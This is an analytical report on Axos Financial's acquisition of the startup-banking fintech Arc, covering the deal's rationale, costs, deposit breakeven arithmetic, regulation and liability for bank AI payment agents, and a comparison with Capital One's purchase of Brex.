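It's less clear that Arc suits Axos's existing customers. Arc designed its product for startups funded by investors. Many of Axos's 40,000 customers are presumably more ordinary businesses, such as dentists and building contractors, who may want the cards and permissions but have no use for a runway calculation or venture debt. But Garrabrants said Axos would first focus on connecting Arc to its banking platform and serving existing small business clients.

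### AI for customers

Axos had used AI to improve its own operations, and Walsh credited it with some of the past year's savings in running costs. But Garrabrants said Axos had never given its clients an AI product. Arc had one, called Archie. Garrabrants also wants to bring similar tools to consumers and larger commercial clients.

His statement that Axos had no such product is fairly safe to believe, because any customer who had used one could contradict it. His claim that Arc had "really figured that out" for small businesses is harder to check, because neither he nor Arc gave figures for the product's use or accuracy.

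Axos may also have bought less AI technology than the praise suggests, since it isn't public what rights to Archie's core technology went to F2. A consumer version would also need a lot of new work, because someone with a salary and a mortgage has different questions from a founder spending investors' money.

### Owning the software

Axos owns and runs UDB, the digital banking platform for its consumer accounts. Garrabrants said this control lets Axos analyse why customers call and automate the work behind those calls. He said deposits have grown more than sevenfold, over a period he didn't specify, while Axos has added hardly anyone to consumer deposit operations.

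Axos can't do the same for commercial clients, because outside suppliers own the software. Axos had just switched to a new commercial platform that Garrabrants said the research firm Gartner rates highly, but he objected that Axos can't develop it as it likes. With Arc's software, Axos could, for example, later offer businesses the crypto payments it is introducing for consumers.

The June quarter gives his argument some support. Axos moved the Jenius savings accounts onto UDB, and its non-interest expense still fell by about $1 million from the previous quarter, excluding the legal charge. Garrabrants said Axos added some staff abroad to take calls, but the calls soon decreased. But a savings account is about the simplest product a bank offers. An account with five users, each with different spending limits, gives people more reasons to call, so Axos may save less on business customers.

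Axos now owns Arc's app, including its connections to other software and its system of employee permissions. Stripe, Fifth Third and Pershing still provided the accounts when the sale closed, so Axos will control those accounts only after it replaces these suppliers. The AI model probably comes from another company too, and Axos's larger commercial clients remain on a third-party platform for now.

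### People Axos planned to hire

Arc came with product staff, salespeople and software engineers. Garrabrants told David Feaster, an analyst at Raymond James, that Axos already had vacancies for people like them. One was for customer-facing AI work, and he said "now we have somebody" for it. In his view, the purchase partly brought forward hiring that Axos would have done anyway. He also said Axos needs more product people because engineers can now build software so quickly that the product team is under pressure.

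This is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much hiring the purchase replaced. Garrabrants didn't say how many people came from Arc, how many of the vacancies they filled or how long they had agreed to stay. If Axos would otherwise have recruited only half of them, the other half are an extra cost. Some may also have joined Arc because they wanted to work at a startup, and Muir had already left for F2.

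### Startups and their cash

Garrabrants described early-stage startups as a new segment for Axos, but he also mentioned an existing "technology business" that could serve Arc's clients as they grow. Banxta's *Does Axos Bank accept AI and SaaS businesses?* (2026), a guide to banks' policies, quotes an Axos web page that offers technology firms banking "from early stage to IPO and beyond". Banxta checked the page in October, so Axos may have written it after the purchase. Axos gains Arc's existing customers, including companies from Y Combinator, and a product that suits them.

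These companies' cash is probably small next to Axos's existing deposits. Quartr's *Axos Financial (AX) investor relations material* (2026) lists total deposits of $25.4 billion at the end of September. To increase that by 1%, Arc would have to bring in about $254 million, which is 254 customers with $1 million each or 2,540 with $100,000 each. Garrabrants expected some of the companies' cash to move to Axos eventually and still forecast fairly stable deposit costs and lending margins.

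Axos didn't urgently need more deposits, either. Its deposits rose by about $0.8 billion in the September quarter, but the Capital One purchase added about $1.9 billion, so its other deposits must have fallen by about $1.1 billion. That fits what Garrabrants said in July about using the Capital One money to cut back on expensive deposits from institutions. Loans held for investment grew by only $317 million in the quarter, so Axos had little immediate need for extra money to lend.

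Axos would gain more from cheap deposits. At the end of June it had over $3.8 billion in deposits that paid no interest, and Garrabrants said he wanted more of them from customers including small businesses. But Arc pays its customers a yield on their balances, and startups that chose Arc partly for the yield may not accept an account without one. Garrabrants didn't say what Arc's deposits would cost Axos.

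### Was it an AI deal or a deposit deal?

Press accounts of the purchase differ in emphasis. Reosti (2026), in *Axos to buy San Francisco fintech and its AI technology*, put AI in the headline and compared the deal to Capital One's $5 billion purchase of Brex, an AI-native payments company. The Next Web also presented Arc as an AI company, but said Axos also wanted its other software and its place in the startup world. Bacudo and Banking Dive both put small businesses first, and Banking Dive didn't mention AI.

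Garrabrants had called Arc a "deposit-related" acquisition. But later in the call, when Feaster asked how Axos was coping with three "deposit-focused deals", Garrabrants said Arc was different from the other two, Jenius and Capital One, because it was a fintech with a team and a "unique capability".

AI alone does not explain the deal, because most of what Garrabrants wanted for the business with three employees, including debit cards, spending limits and positive pay, does not need it. The deal also differs from the Jenius deal, which brought in a known sum of deposits on a known date. Axos has not given an amount or a date for any deposits from Arc.

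Axos appears to have bought Arc for its business banking software and the team behind it, in the hope that deposits will follow. Companies tend to keep their working cash where they make their payments. Garrabrants said Axos's treasury management services had already helped it win low-cost deposits from the investment funds it lends to. New accounts don't always bring in much money, however. Jenius customers opened more than 3,400 Axos checking accounts within a few months, but Garrabrants said the balances were too small to make much difference. AI may help Arc attract customers, but the call gives little reason to think that Axos bought Arc mainly for Archie.

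### Why did Arc sell?

Lombardo told customers that Arc wanted direct access to banking infrastructure, a broader range of products and greater scale, and that some features, such as accounts held directly at a bank, were "structurally harder" to offer as an independent fintech. That difficulty doesn't fully explain the sale, since Arc could have offered such accounts while staying independent.

Garrabrants was blunter. Arc wasn't profitable, and he said it "didn't have the funding" to reach as many businesses as Axos can. Lombardo mentioned "more resources" only in passing, which is understandable in a letter to customers who keep their companies' money with Arc. Neither said how much cash Arc had left or whether it had tried to raise more.

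A shortage of money would explain the sale better than infrastructure does. It would also have made it hard for Arc to insist on a high price, which fits the small effect of the purchase on Axos's accounts. But Garrabrants had an interest in explaining the sale this way, because Axos could supply money and customers if Arc had a good product and lacked only those, but could help much less if startups didn't want the product enough to pay for it.

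### What else could Axos have done?

Axos had at least three alternatives to buying Arc.

| Option | What Axos would get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build its own software | Full control and a design for its existing customers | It has to recruit the team and wait for the product |
| License software from a supplier | A finished product | The supplier controls changes and can sell the same product to rivals |
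| Become Arc's partner bank | Deposits from Arc's customers | Arc keeps the software and might run out of money |
| Buy Arc | Software, staff and customers together | Axos takes on Arc's costs and still has to connect the systems |

Axos could probably have built something similar. It develops its own consumer software and was already recruiting. Arc took five years to get this far, but Axos could have copied what worked, and Garrabrants said that software is now much quicker to build. This weakens the case for buying Arc's code more than the case for buying a team that knows these customers and working connections to other companies' systems.

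Licensing would not have fixed the lack of control that Garrabrants complained about. But Axos had just moved its larger clients to another supplier's platform, so it was evidently willing to use outside software when the product was good enough. On the call, Garrabrants said only that it was "really difficult" to get a digital service of this kind at a reasonable cost. He named no supplier that Axos had considered and gave no prices.

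Axos's purchase of the whole business is further evidence that it wanted the software and the team. If it had mainly wanted deposits, it could have asked to replace Fifth Third as Arc's partner bank. Arc had changed banks before, and Axos would have received the cash without taking on an unprofitable company.

Outsiders can check some of this, such as what Axos's business accounts offer and what Arc's app does. But they have only management's word that customers leave because Axos lacks these features, that Axos would have hired people like Arc's staff anyway, and that it couldn't get a comparable product at a reasonable cost. The case for buying Arc rather than building or licensing a product depends heavily on those three claims.

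## How far has the integration gone, and what would make the deal pay?

Axos has owned Arc since about mid-July 2026, but there is no public sign that it has finished connecting Arc to its own systems or brought in any of the cash that Arc's customers keep elsewhere. Axos now pays Arc's running costs, and to cover them it needs extra income from deposits, fees and clients who would otherwise have left.

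### The plan and where it stands

On the July call, Garrabrants said Axos first has to connect Arc's platform to "all our APIs", the interfaces Axos's programs use to exchange data and instructions (*Axos Financial, Inc. (AX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). For an account at Axos Bank, Arc's app has to work with the bank's systems instead of Stripe's, and those systems have to apply the approval rules and card limits that the customer has set in Arc.

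Arc also has to fit into UDB, the platform Axos built for consumers. Garrabrants wanted customers with both personal and business accounts to switch between them with a slider, much as Uber's customers switch between rides and meals. He admitted to "a little trickiness" in this, probably partly because of permissions. One person can usually do anything in a personal account, while a company's bookkeeper may be allowed to enter payments but not approve them.

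Once the systems work together, Axos can offer Arc to its existing small business clients. It could then keep their accounts and win some of the business they give to a second bank. Axos also wants to bring over deposits that Arc controls at other institutions.

Axos could eventually connect Arc to Verdant, the equipment leasing company it bought in 2025. A business that leases a machine through Verdant could log in to Arc to manage the lease and, with one click, open a deposit account on special terms. Garrabrants didn't expect this soon because an outside company currently services Verdant's leases.

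He had no timetable for the main work either. Arc's team thought the connection would be relatively easy, and he wanted to confirm that it could be done that fast.

Axos published its September-quarter results on 29 October. In the statement StockStory quoted, Garrabrants talked about lending and interest margins and didn't mention Arc. No later announcement has turned up of a launch to Axos's small business clients, of Arc accounts at Axos Bank, or of a date for either. Axos's engineers may still have done a lot of work that customers can't see. But the deposits probably haven't moved on any large scale, because customers would need notice and new account details, which would make the move hard to keep quiet.

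### Arc's effect on Axos's costs and income

Walsh told analysts to expect about $1 million a month of extra non-interest expense as Axos integrates Arc. That is about $3 million a quarter, or 1.5% of the group's $205.9 million non-interest expense in the June quarter. Excluding that quarter's $21 million legal charge, it is 1.6%.

The cost over a year is $12 million. At the 26% to 27% tax rate Walsh forecast, that would reduce profit by just under $9 million, or about 15 cents a share. Axos earned $8.48 a share in fiscal 2026, according to the Associated Press.

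The forecast also gives a rough idea of Arc's size. Assuming an employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits, $12 million would pay for 48 people and leave nothing for software, offices or suppliers.

Walsh gave only the cost. Garrabrants joked that he was "sandbagging a little bit", or being deliberately cautious, because Arc also earns fees. Those fees didn't cover Arc's costs before the sale, but Garrabrants expected the benefits to exceed the costs when the deposits moved.

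Costs rose in the September quarter, the first to include Arc. StockStory reports revenue of $395.1 million and an efficiency ratio (non-interest expense as a share of revenue) of 49.5%. Non-interest expense was therefore about $196 million, roughly $11 million more than the June quarter's figure without the legal charge. Axos owned Arc for about two and a half months of the September quarter. If Walsh's forecast was right, Arc accounts for around $2.5 million of the increase, and most of it came from elsewhere in the group.

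Arc's income is even harder to find. Axos's revenue other than net interest was $63.8 million in the September quarter, up $1.9 million from $61.9 million in the June quarter, based on StockStory's figures for June. The increase isn't an estimate of Arc's fees, because the June figure included $4.2 million from borrowers who repaid their loans early. Walsh considered that amount unusually high, and a drop in those payments could hide new income from Arc.

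Garrabrants said that combined spending on staff and professional services, including Arc's, wouldn't grow more than revenue. But revenue in the September quarter was 22.2% higher than a year earlier, so Axos could stay within that limit even if Arc cost several times what Walsh expected.

He also said it was fair to expect a flat or improving efficiency ratio. Without the legal charge, the ratio was 48.7% in the June quarter, so 49.5% is slightly worse. Without $2.5 million for Arc, the 49.5% would have been 48.9%, so Arc made a small difference. One quarter is too short to judge a forecast for the year.

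### How many deposits would cover the costs?

Axos hasn't said how much Arc's customers would have to bring over for the purchase to cover its running costs. A simple equation gives a rough answer:

D × s + F = C

D is the amount of deposits moved to Axos. C is the yearly cost Arc adds, and F is the yearly fee income it adds. The funding saving, s, is what Axos gains each year per dollar moved, net of any income Arc loses from its partner banks.

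Neither company has published the relevant rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose Axos would otherwise pay 4% for a large deposit from an institution. Arc's partner banks pay 3% on its customers' cash, of which Arc passes on 2% and keeps 1%. If the cash moves to Axos and the customers still get 2%, Axos saves 2 percentage points. But Arc no longer earns its 1%, so the group gains only 1 percentage point.

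If C is Walsh's $12 million and Arc earns no fees, Axos needs $1.2 billion of deposits when s is 1%, or $600 million when s is 2%. Arc does earn some fees, and the table shows how much they would reduce the deposits needed.

| Assumed saving per dollar (s) | Deposits needed with no fees | With $3 million of fees a year | With $6 million of fees a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
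| 1% | $1.2 billion | $900 million | $600 million |
| 2% | $600 million | $450 million | $300 million |

The $600 million is about a quarter of what the Jenius purchase brought in, and 2.4% of Axos's total deposits at the end of June.

The value of s should include only what Axos saves on each dollar of funding by using Arc's deposits, because Axos could have made the same loans with money from other depositors. Using Axos's net interest margin, which is its net interest income as a share of the assets that earn interest, would overstate Arc's contribution. That margin was 4.54% in the June quarter, and at that rate only $264 million of deposits would cover the $12 million.

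The saving could be close to zero at first. Walsh expected the Capital One deposits to leave Axos with surplus cash for at least a quarter. If Arc's deposits arrive while Axos still has that surplus, they save money only to the extent that Axos can let more expensive deposits go.

Deposit insurance is another constraint. If Arc's customers each kept only the insured $250,000 at Axos Bank, Axos would need 4,800 of them to reach $1.2 billion, or 2,400 to reach $600 million. Arc has claimed "thousands" of customers, so 2,400 may be achievable, but many startups have less than $250,000 to deposit. Axos could get more from larger customers through a reciprocal deposit network.

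The cash Arc has moved into Treasuries adds to F but not to D, and Garrabrants said Axos would have to "work that". If the fee were 0.25% a year, $400 million in Treasuries would bring in $1 million a year. Axos might earn more by turning that money back into deposits, but customers used to Treasury returns would probably want a similar rate from the bank, so the saving would be small.

Fees alone could in theory cover the costs. If Arc charges borrowers a single fee of 1% to 2% on loans from its debt marketplace, it would need to arrange $600 million to $1.2 billion of loans a year to earn $12 million.

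C may be lower than $12 million, since the pay of people Axos would have hired anyway isn't really a cost of the purchase. If such pay made up a third of the $12 million, C would be $8 million, and the deposits needed without fees would fall to $800 million or $400 million. C could also be higher, since tens of thousands of new users would need support and Walsh didn't say whether his forecast allows for that.

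These sums leave out the undisclosed purchase price, so they show what the deal needs to cover its running costs, not to earn back what Axos paid. If Axos had paid $50 million and wanted a return of 10% a year before tax, it would need another $5 million a year. Without fees, the deposits needed would rise from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion at s = 1%, and from $600 million to $850 million at s = 2%.

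### Clients who would otherwise leave

The equation also leaves out the benefit Garrabrants talked about most, keeping small businesses that outgrow their Axos accounts. A deposit that stays because of Arc is worth as much as a new one on the same terms. If it sits in a checking account that pays no interest, it may be worth more than a deposit from Arc's own customers.

Suppose Arc persuades 2,000 of Axos's small business customers, about 5%, to stay each year, and each keeps $50,000 there, for a total of $100 million. If replacing those deposits would cost Axos an extra 3% a year, the benefit is $3 million, a quarter of Arc's yearly cost. If Arc keeps another 2,000 customers each year and none of them leaves later, the benefit reaches $12 million in the fourth year, enough to cover Arc's running costs without any revenue from Arc's own customers.

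Retention could therefore be as valuable as moving Arc's deposits, but the example includes only businesses that would otherwise have left. A client who would have stayed anyway and now uses Arc for free adds cost and no benefit. To tell the difference, Axos would need to compare account closure rates at similar businesses with and without Arc.

One set of figures from the call suggests small businesses weren't adding much money before the purchase. Deposits that pay no interest grew by $439 million in the June quarter. Garrabrants attributed about $150 million of this to the clearing business, $100 million to commercial borrowers, $100 million to private banking and $120 million to specialty and fund banking. He had also listed small business deposits among the reasons for the growth in his prepared remarks, but the other rough amounts add up to slightly more than the whole increase, so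 small businesses can't have contributed much unless another group's deposits fell. Such a small contribution would fit his account of clients leaving as they grow, but it would also fit thousands of new accounts with very little in them, in which case Arc would help much less.

### What could go wrong?

Delay is the most predictable risk, because Axos pays about $1 million a month whether or not the systems are connected. Suppose the finished product brings in $18 million a year and costs $12 million, leaving a surplus of $6 million. A year's delay would cost $12 million, less whatever fees Arc earns in the meantime, and Axos could need two years of that surplus to recover the loss.

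The deposits can shrink while Axos waits, even if no customer leaves. In the earlier hypothetical, the startup's $2.4 million would fall to $600,000 in a year unless it raised or borrowed more. Arc therefore needs a steady supply of newly funded customers to keep its total deposits level.

Customers may also leave when Axos asks them to change banks. Garrabrants said that Axos lost hardly any accounts when it moved the Jenius customers, that there were almost no complaints and that balances grew afterwards. But Jenius was closing, so its customers had to move their money anyway, and they had simple savings accounts. A startup may also have to switch over its payroll, supplier payments and customer payments. The Capital One portfolio is a less encouraging precedent, because it shrank by about 40% before completion. If Arc's customers had $800 million available to move and a quarter of it went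 elsewhere, Axos would get just the $600 million it needs at s = 2%, with no margin for other setbacks.

The engineers who built Arc's software are most useful while Axos is connecting it to the bank. If several of them left during that work, others would have to learn the code, adding to the delay. Garrabrants praised the team but also said Axos had a great deal of other technical work, so some of Arc's engineers may end up on projects that do little for Arc's customers.

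Axos's published accounts won't easily reveal any of this:

- An extra $12 million a year would raise Axos's net interest margin by only about 0.04 percentage points. The margin rose by 0.10 points in the September quarter alone, so Arc's deposits would be lost among other changes.
- Axos reports consumer and small business deposits together. At the end of June they came to about $14 billion, and the retirement savings from Capital One presumably go into the same group. Only a separate figure for Arc would show how much its customers had moved.
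- Salaries for the whole group would hardly change if a few of Arc's engineers left. Product releases are a better guide, although they can slow down for other reasons.
- The notes to Axos's accounts may show how much goodwill it recorded for Arc. A later write-down would mean that management expects less from the business than it paid for, but Arc may be too small for Axos to report this separately.

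Arc's legal disclosures may give the earliest evidence of a move to Axos Bank, because Arc would have to change them before offering accounts there. OpenCapital's *Axos Financial, Inc. AX Q1 2026 earnings* lists 28 January 2027 as the date of Axos's next results, which will cover the first full quarter with Arc in the group.

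## What rules apply when a bank offers an AI agent that handles money?

US bank regulators have published guidance that touches on AI agents, but none of it sets a binding limit on what an agent may pay or requires a person to approve the payment. If an agent pays a fraudster, commercial law written long before such software existed mostly determines who loses the money, and for a business account that is usually the business.

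Arc's AI doesn't appear to make payments yet, but a payment agent would be an obvious next step.

### Who supervises Arc now?

An independent fintech gets much of its oversight from the banks it works with. Regulators have traditionally held each bank responsible for its own suppliers, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025), a law firm's note. Arc therefore presumably answered mainly to Stripe and, through Stripe, to Fifth Third. Now it belongs to a group with several federal supervisors:

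- The OCC supervises Axos Bank. It can examine the bank's records and systems, order it to stop a practice and fine it.
- The Federal Reserve supervises the parent, Axos Financial, as a savings and loan holding company (a company that controls a savings bank). It can also examine the parent's other subsidiaries, which now include Arc.
- The FDIC insures the bank's deposits and has its own power to examine the bank.
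- The CFPB enforces consumer law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. It would matter more if Axos gave consumers an agent too.

Federal law also lets regulators examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank had done it. The OCC could therefore examine Arc's software once Axos Bank relied on it, just as it could with an independent supplier's. The bigger change is that the Federal Reserve can now examine Arc as a company.

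Axos Financial bought Arc, so Arc is the bank's sister company. Any deal between the two must be at least as good for the bank as a similar deal with an unrelated company. Axos can't, for example, have the bank overpay Arc to cover the cost of developing an agent.

On 27 August 2026, the OCC and FDIC finalised a rule that sets a higher standard for formally criticising a bank, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). The rule focuses examiners more narrowly on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop such policies, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

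### What guidance covers models, agents and suppliers?

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance on how banks should test and control their models. The new guidance, which the OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules.

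Most of what Arc sells therefore falls outside it. Archie is almost certainly generative AI, Arc's automatic transfers follow fixed rules, and a runway calculation is arithmetic. The software that estimates what loan a company could get might fall within it if it uses statistical methods.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and Axos has about that much. Whether Axos is above or below the threshold makes little difference, because the agencies also say they won't criticise a bank for not complying.

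The OCC addressed agents directly on 4 November 2026, when it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI in general. The OCC (2026) lists payments among the uses it has in mind. The framework has sections on testing, audit records, suppliers and two kinds of human control, "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". The first usually means that a person approves an action before it happens, and the second usually means that a person watches and can step in.

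Banks may classify an AI system by its possible consequences, how much agency they give it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A simple agent that can wire $40,000 on its own could therefore rank as riskier than a very capable one that only reads accounting records.

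The OCC says the framework creates no new expectations and that banks needn't assess themselves against it. A bank that knows what examiners may ask will probably prepare answers anyway. But the framework is for the OCC's examiners, and the Federal Reserve supervises Arc. If Arc offers the agent, OCC examiners could review it only through the work it does for Axos Bank.

Guidance from 2023 on outside suppliers still applies. It covers services from affiliates, so Axos Bank should treat Arc as a supplier, along with whichever company provides the AI model. Under the guidance, banks should oversee critical activities more closely and keep a complete inventory of suppliers.

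On 11 September 2026 the agencies proposed looser guidance to replace the 2023 text. Both versions are non-binding. The proposal would drop the "critical activities" category and concentrate on relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or material harm to the bank's finances, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would still be liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The agencies are taking comments until 16 December and will withdraw the 2023 text only when the new one is final, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

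In the spring, the OCC wrote that banks "may consider expanding" their use of agents for material financial decisions, but warned that such systems are hard to explain and validate, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). By October, US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

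### Who pays for a forged $40,000 invoice?

Suppose our startup now has a checking account at Axos Bank and an AI agent that helps with bills. A fraudster copies a real supplier's $40,000 invoice and changes only the account number. The agent checks the supplier's name and the amount against the books, and both match. The startup's money goes to the fraudster by wire.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs business wires and most ACH payments that a business sends. Under Article 4A, the first question is whether the customer authorised the payment. US law generally treats software as a tool, not as a legal agent, so authorisation depends on what the company allowed the software to do. If a founder approved the payment, or had let the agent pay bills of up to $50,000, the company authorised it, even though the invoice was forged. The bank can keep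 the $40,000 it took from the account, and the startup has to pursue the fraudster.

The name on the payment probably won't help either, because a receiving bank can generally rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. Studco Building Systems lost more than $550,000 after fraudsters posing as a supplier sent it new account details. It sued the credit union that received the money and won at trial, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2025 because the credit union hadn't actually known about the mismatch.

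The security procedure is the method the bank and the company have agreed on for checking that a payment order comes from the company, such as a code or a second approval. It matters when the company did not authorise the payment, for instance because a thief stole the agent's credentials. It doesn't check whether an invoice is genuine.

The customer normally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and the customer's written restrictions. If the bank doesn't meet these conditions, it must refund the payment, and its terms can't remove that duty. Even if the bank meets them, the customer can shift the loss back to it by proving that the thief was not someone the customer had trusted with payments and did not get in through the customer's own systems or information.

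Two court cases show how much a bank's security procedure can matter. Hackers used an employee's stolen login to take $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri title company. Choice had declined its bank's offer to require two people for every payment, and a federal appeals court left it with the loss in 2014. But in 2012 another appeals court ruled that Patco Construction's bank had an unreasonable security procedure, partly because nobody acted when the bank's software flagged the fraudulent payments as risky.

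The table applies these rules to the forged invoice, assuming that nobody has broken into the startup's systems.

| What the agent does | Who authorises the payment | Who bears the loss, the startup or the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the invoice and reports a match | The employees who enter and approve it | The startup |
| Prepares the payment for approval | The person who approves it | The startup, even if that person relied on the agent's summary |
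| Pays within a limit the startup set | The startup, in advance | The startup |
| Pays above the limit | Possibly nobody | Probably the bank, if it had agreed to enforce the limit and didn't; otherwise the startup may bear it |

The legal result is the same in the first three rows, but the chance of catching the fraud differs. An employee who handles the invoice may notice the new account number. Someone who approves a prepared payment may see only "matches your records", so their approval offers little protection unless the screen also shows that the account is new. When an agent pays on its own, nobody has a chance to catch the fraud before the payment is made.

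The last row depends on where the limit is stored. If it exists only in Arc's app and the bank receives a finished order, the bank may never have agreed to enforce it. Article 4A treats an outside system that carries a customer's order to the bank as the customer's agent, so if the system garbles the order, the customer is bound by the version the bank received. An independent Arc might count as such a system. With Arc in the same corporate group as the bank, a customer could argue that the AI agent is part of the bank's own system, but Article 4A has no specific rule for that situation.

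The startup could also bring a claim against whoever supplied the agent, arguing that the agent did its job badly. The claim would depend on the contract, and business software contracts often cap damages.

A direct account at Axos Bank would at least make the startup's rights clearer. Fifth Third currently receives payment orders from Stripe, so those rights may depend more on Stripe's terms than on Article 4A.

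Customers' own AI agents currently belong in the first row, because Arc's published safeguards limit them to read-only access. This restriction is stronger than an instruction not to pay, because an agent with read-only access can't make a payment even if a forged invoice misleads it. Arc's rule that agents must not ask for passwords is only an instruction, so an agent could break it. If Axos made Arc's optional second approval its security procedure and a startup turned it down, the startup could be in the same position as Choice Escrow.

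### What if it were a personal account?

Consumers have much stronger protection against theft than companies do. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the CFPB's Regulation E cover accounts held for personal, family or household purposes, so they don't cover a company's account.

If a thief uses a consumer's stolen login to transfer $40,000 electronically, the consumer loses at most $50 by reporting the theft within two business days of learning of it. After that the limit is generally $500, though a consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank statement can lose more. The bank has to investigate, and it can't make the consumer bear more of the loss for being careless. A business in the same position could lose the whole $40,000.

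These rules help much less with a forged invoice, because they protect against unauthorised transfers and a consumer who approves a payment has authorised it. They also don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if it was made by someone the consumer gave access to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It isn't settled how this applies to an AI agent. The rules don't cover most wire transfers.

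If Axos builds the slider Garrabrants wants between personal and business accounts, a single stolen login could cost one person $50 on the personal account and $40,000 on the business account.

### Does bank ownership make an agent safer?

The best argument that it does is that supervisors can examine both Arc and the bank, and Axos can build a customer's limits into the system that releases the money. An independent Arc could put limits in its app, but it would need Stripe or a bank to enforce them.

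Ownership also removes an outside check on Arc. Fifth Third and Stripe had their own reasons to be wary of Arc's mistakes, while Axos Bank would be reviewing a sister company whose product the bank's own chief executive has praised to investors.

A bank may also move more slowly, because it has to test an agent, document it and be ready to explain it to examiners. Meow, which is independent, already lets AI agents start payments. But independent companies still face scrutiny, and Morrison Foerster warns fintechs not to expect their partner banks to relax it, even under the proposed guidance.

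The number of exposed customers would grow as well. Garrabrants plans to use "one set of technologies and entitlements" for clients from startups to mid-sized companies, beginning with Axos's tens of thousands of small businesses (*Axos Financial, Inc. (AX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). Suppose one customer in 1,000 receives a $40,000 forgery of a kind the agent always misses. The agent would pay two forgeries totaling $80,000 if the bank had 2,000 customers, and 40 totaling $1.6 million if it had 40,000. The error rate would be the same, but a fraudster who found the weakness would have 20 times as many targets. However, a bank that learns of the first forgery can block that account number for all its customers.

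Regulators might not force Axos to fix such a weakness. A loss of $1.6 million is small for a group of Axos's size, and customers would bear most of it under Article 4A. It could easily fall short of the material financial risk that examiners now look for. Axos would still have a commercial reason to act, since it bought Arc partly to stop small businesses from leaving. As a simple safeguard, the bank could hold any first payment to a new account number until an employee has phoned the supplier to confirm it.

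## How else have banks and fintechs joined software to a charter?

Axos joined Arc's software to a charter by buying the company. Other fintechs have obtained their own charters by applying for one or buying a small bank, and many still work through partner banks. Selling to a bank is usually the fastest route for a fintech, but most of the work of connecting the two companies comes after the sale. A fintech that wants its own charter has to do much of that work before it opens, and it needs more money than Arc seems to have had.

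### Capital One and Brex

The biggest recent case is Capital One's purchase of Brex, which sells corporate cards, expense software and payment services. Brex started in 2017 and, like Arc, first sold to startups. Capital One said Brex had more than 25,000 customers by the time of the sale, including DoorDash and TikTok.

Capital One announced on 22 January 2026 that it would acquire Brex for $5.15 billion, roughly half in cash and half in Capital One shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *Capital One Agrees to Acquire Fintech Brex for $5.1 Billion* (2026). It expected to close the deal in the middle of the year but closed it on 7 April, less than 11 weeks after the announcement. Axos closed its purchase of Arc only a week or two after announcing it.

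Quartr's *Capital One Financial (COF) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives $4.5 billion as the price at closing. This is most likely below the agreed price because Capital One's shares fell, though they would have to have fallen by about a quarter to explain the whole gap. Capital One may also have counted some of the agreed price as future pay for Brex's staff in its accounts.

On the July call with analysts, Capital One's chief executive, Richard Fairbank, said he had bought Brex for its success in corporate cards, its technology and its people (VectorShift publishes a transcript). He particularly values that Brex built its own systems, from the basic infrastructure up to the app, whereas Arc rents its lower layers from Stripe and others. Capital One and Axos both called their purchases AI-native in press releases, but Fairbank didn't mention AI in that answer.

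Brex's founder, Pedro Franceschi, stayed on as chief executive. According to Brex, he said that Capital One offered a scale Brex would have needed years to build alone. Brex had tried to get its own charter by applying to open an industrial bank in Utah in 2021, but it withdrew the application the same year.

The clearest early gain is cheaper funding. A card company needs a lot of it because it pays for its customers' purchases before they pay it back. Fairbank said Brex was already benefiting from the move to Capital One's balance sheet, a change that probably required nothing from Brex's customers. Axos can't gain as quickly from Arc, because Arc mainly arranges loans from outside lenders. Axos's gain depends on customers moving their deposits.

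Capital One had also begun passing good sales leads to Brex, with "very promising early results", though Fairbank gave no numbers. Other benefits need more integration. Capital One has to build data connections and adjust its models to Brex's customers before it can use its full marketing operation for them. Its travel portal will probably reach Brex only after Capital One finishes other work on it. Fairbank also wants to bring Brex's features to Capital One's small business card customers, much as Garrabrants wants to offer Arc to Axos's customers. Both said this would take time.

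Barclays analyst Terry Ma suggested that Capital One had promised to speed up Brex's growth almost from day one. Fairbank said he had promised only to start work on it right away.

According to AlphaSense's *Capital One Financial Corp Earnings*, a machine-written summary, the reported benefits by the October call were still the brand, cheaper funding and customer referrals. Capital One planned to keep technical integration "targeted and measured" so that Brex could concentrate on growing. Axos can't move as slowly, because it can't offer Arc's customers accounts at Axos Bank until it has connected the systems.

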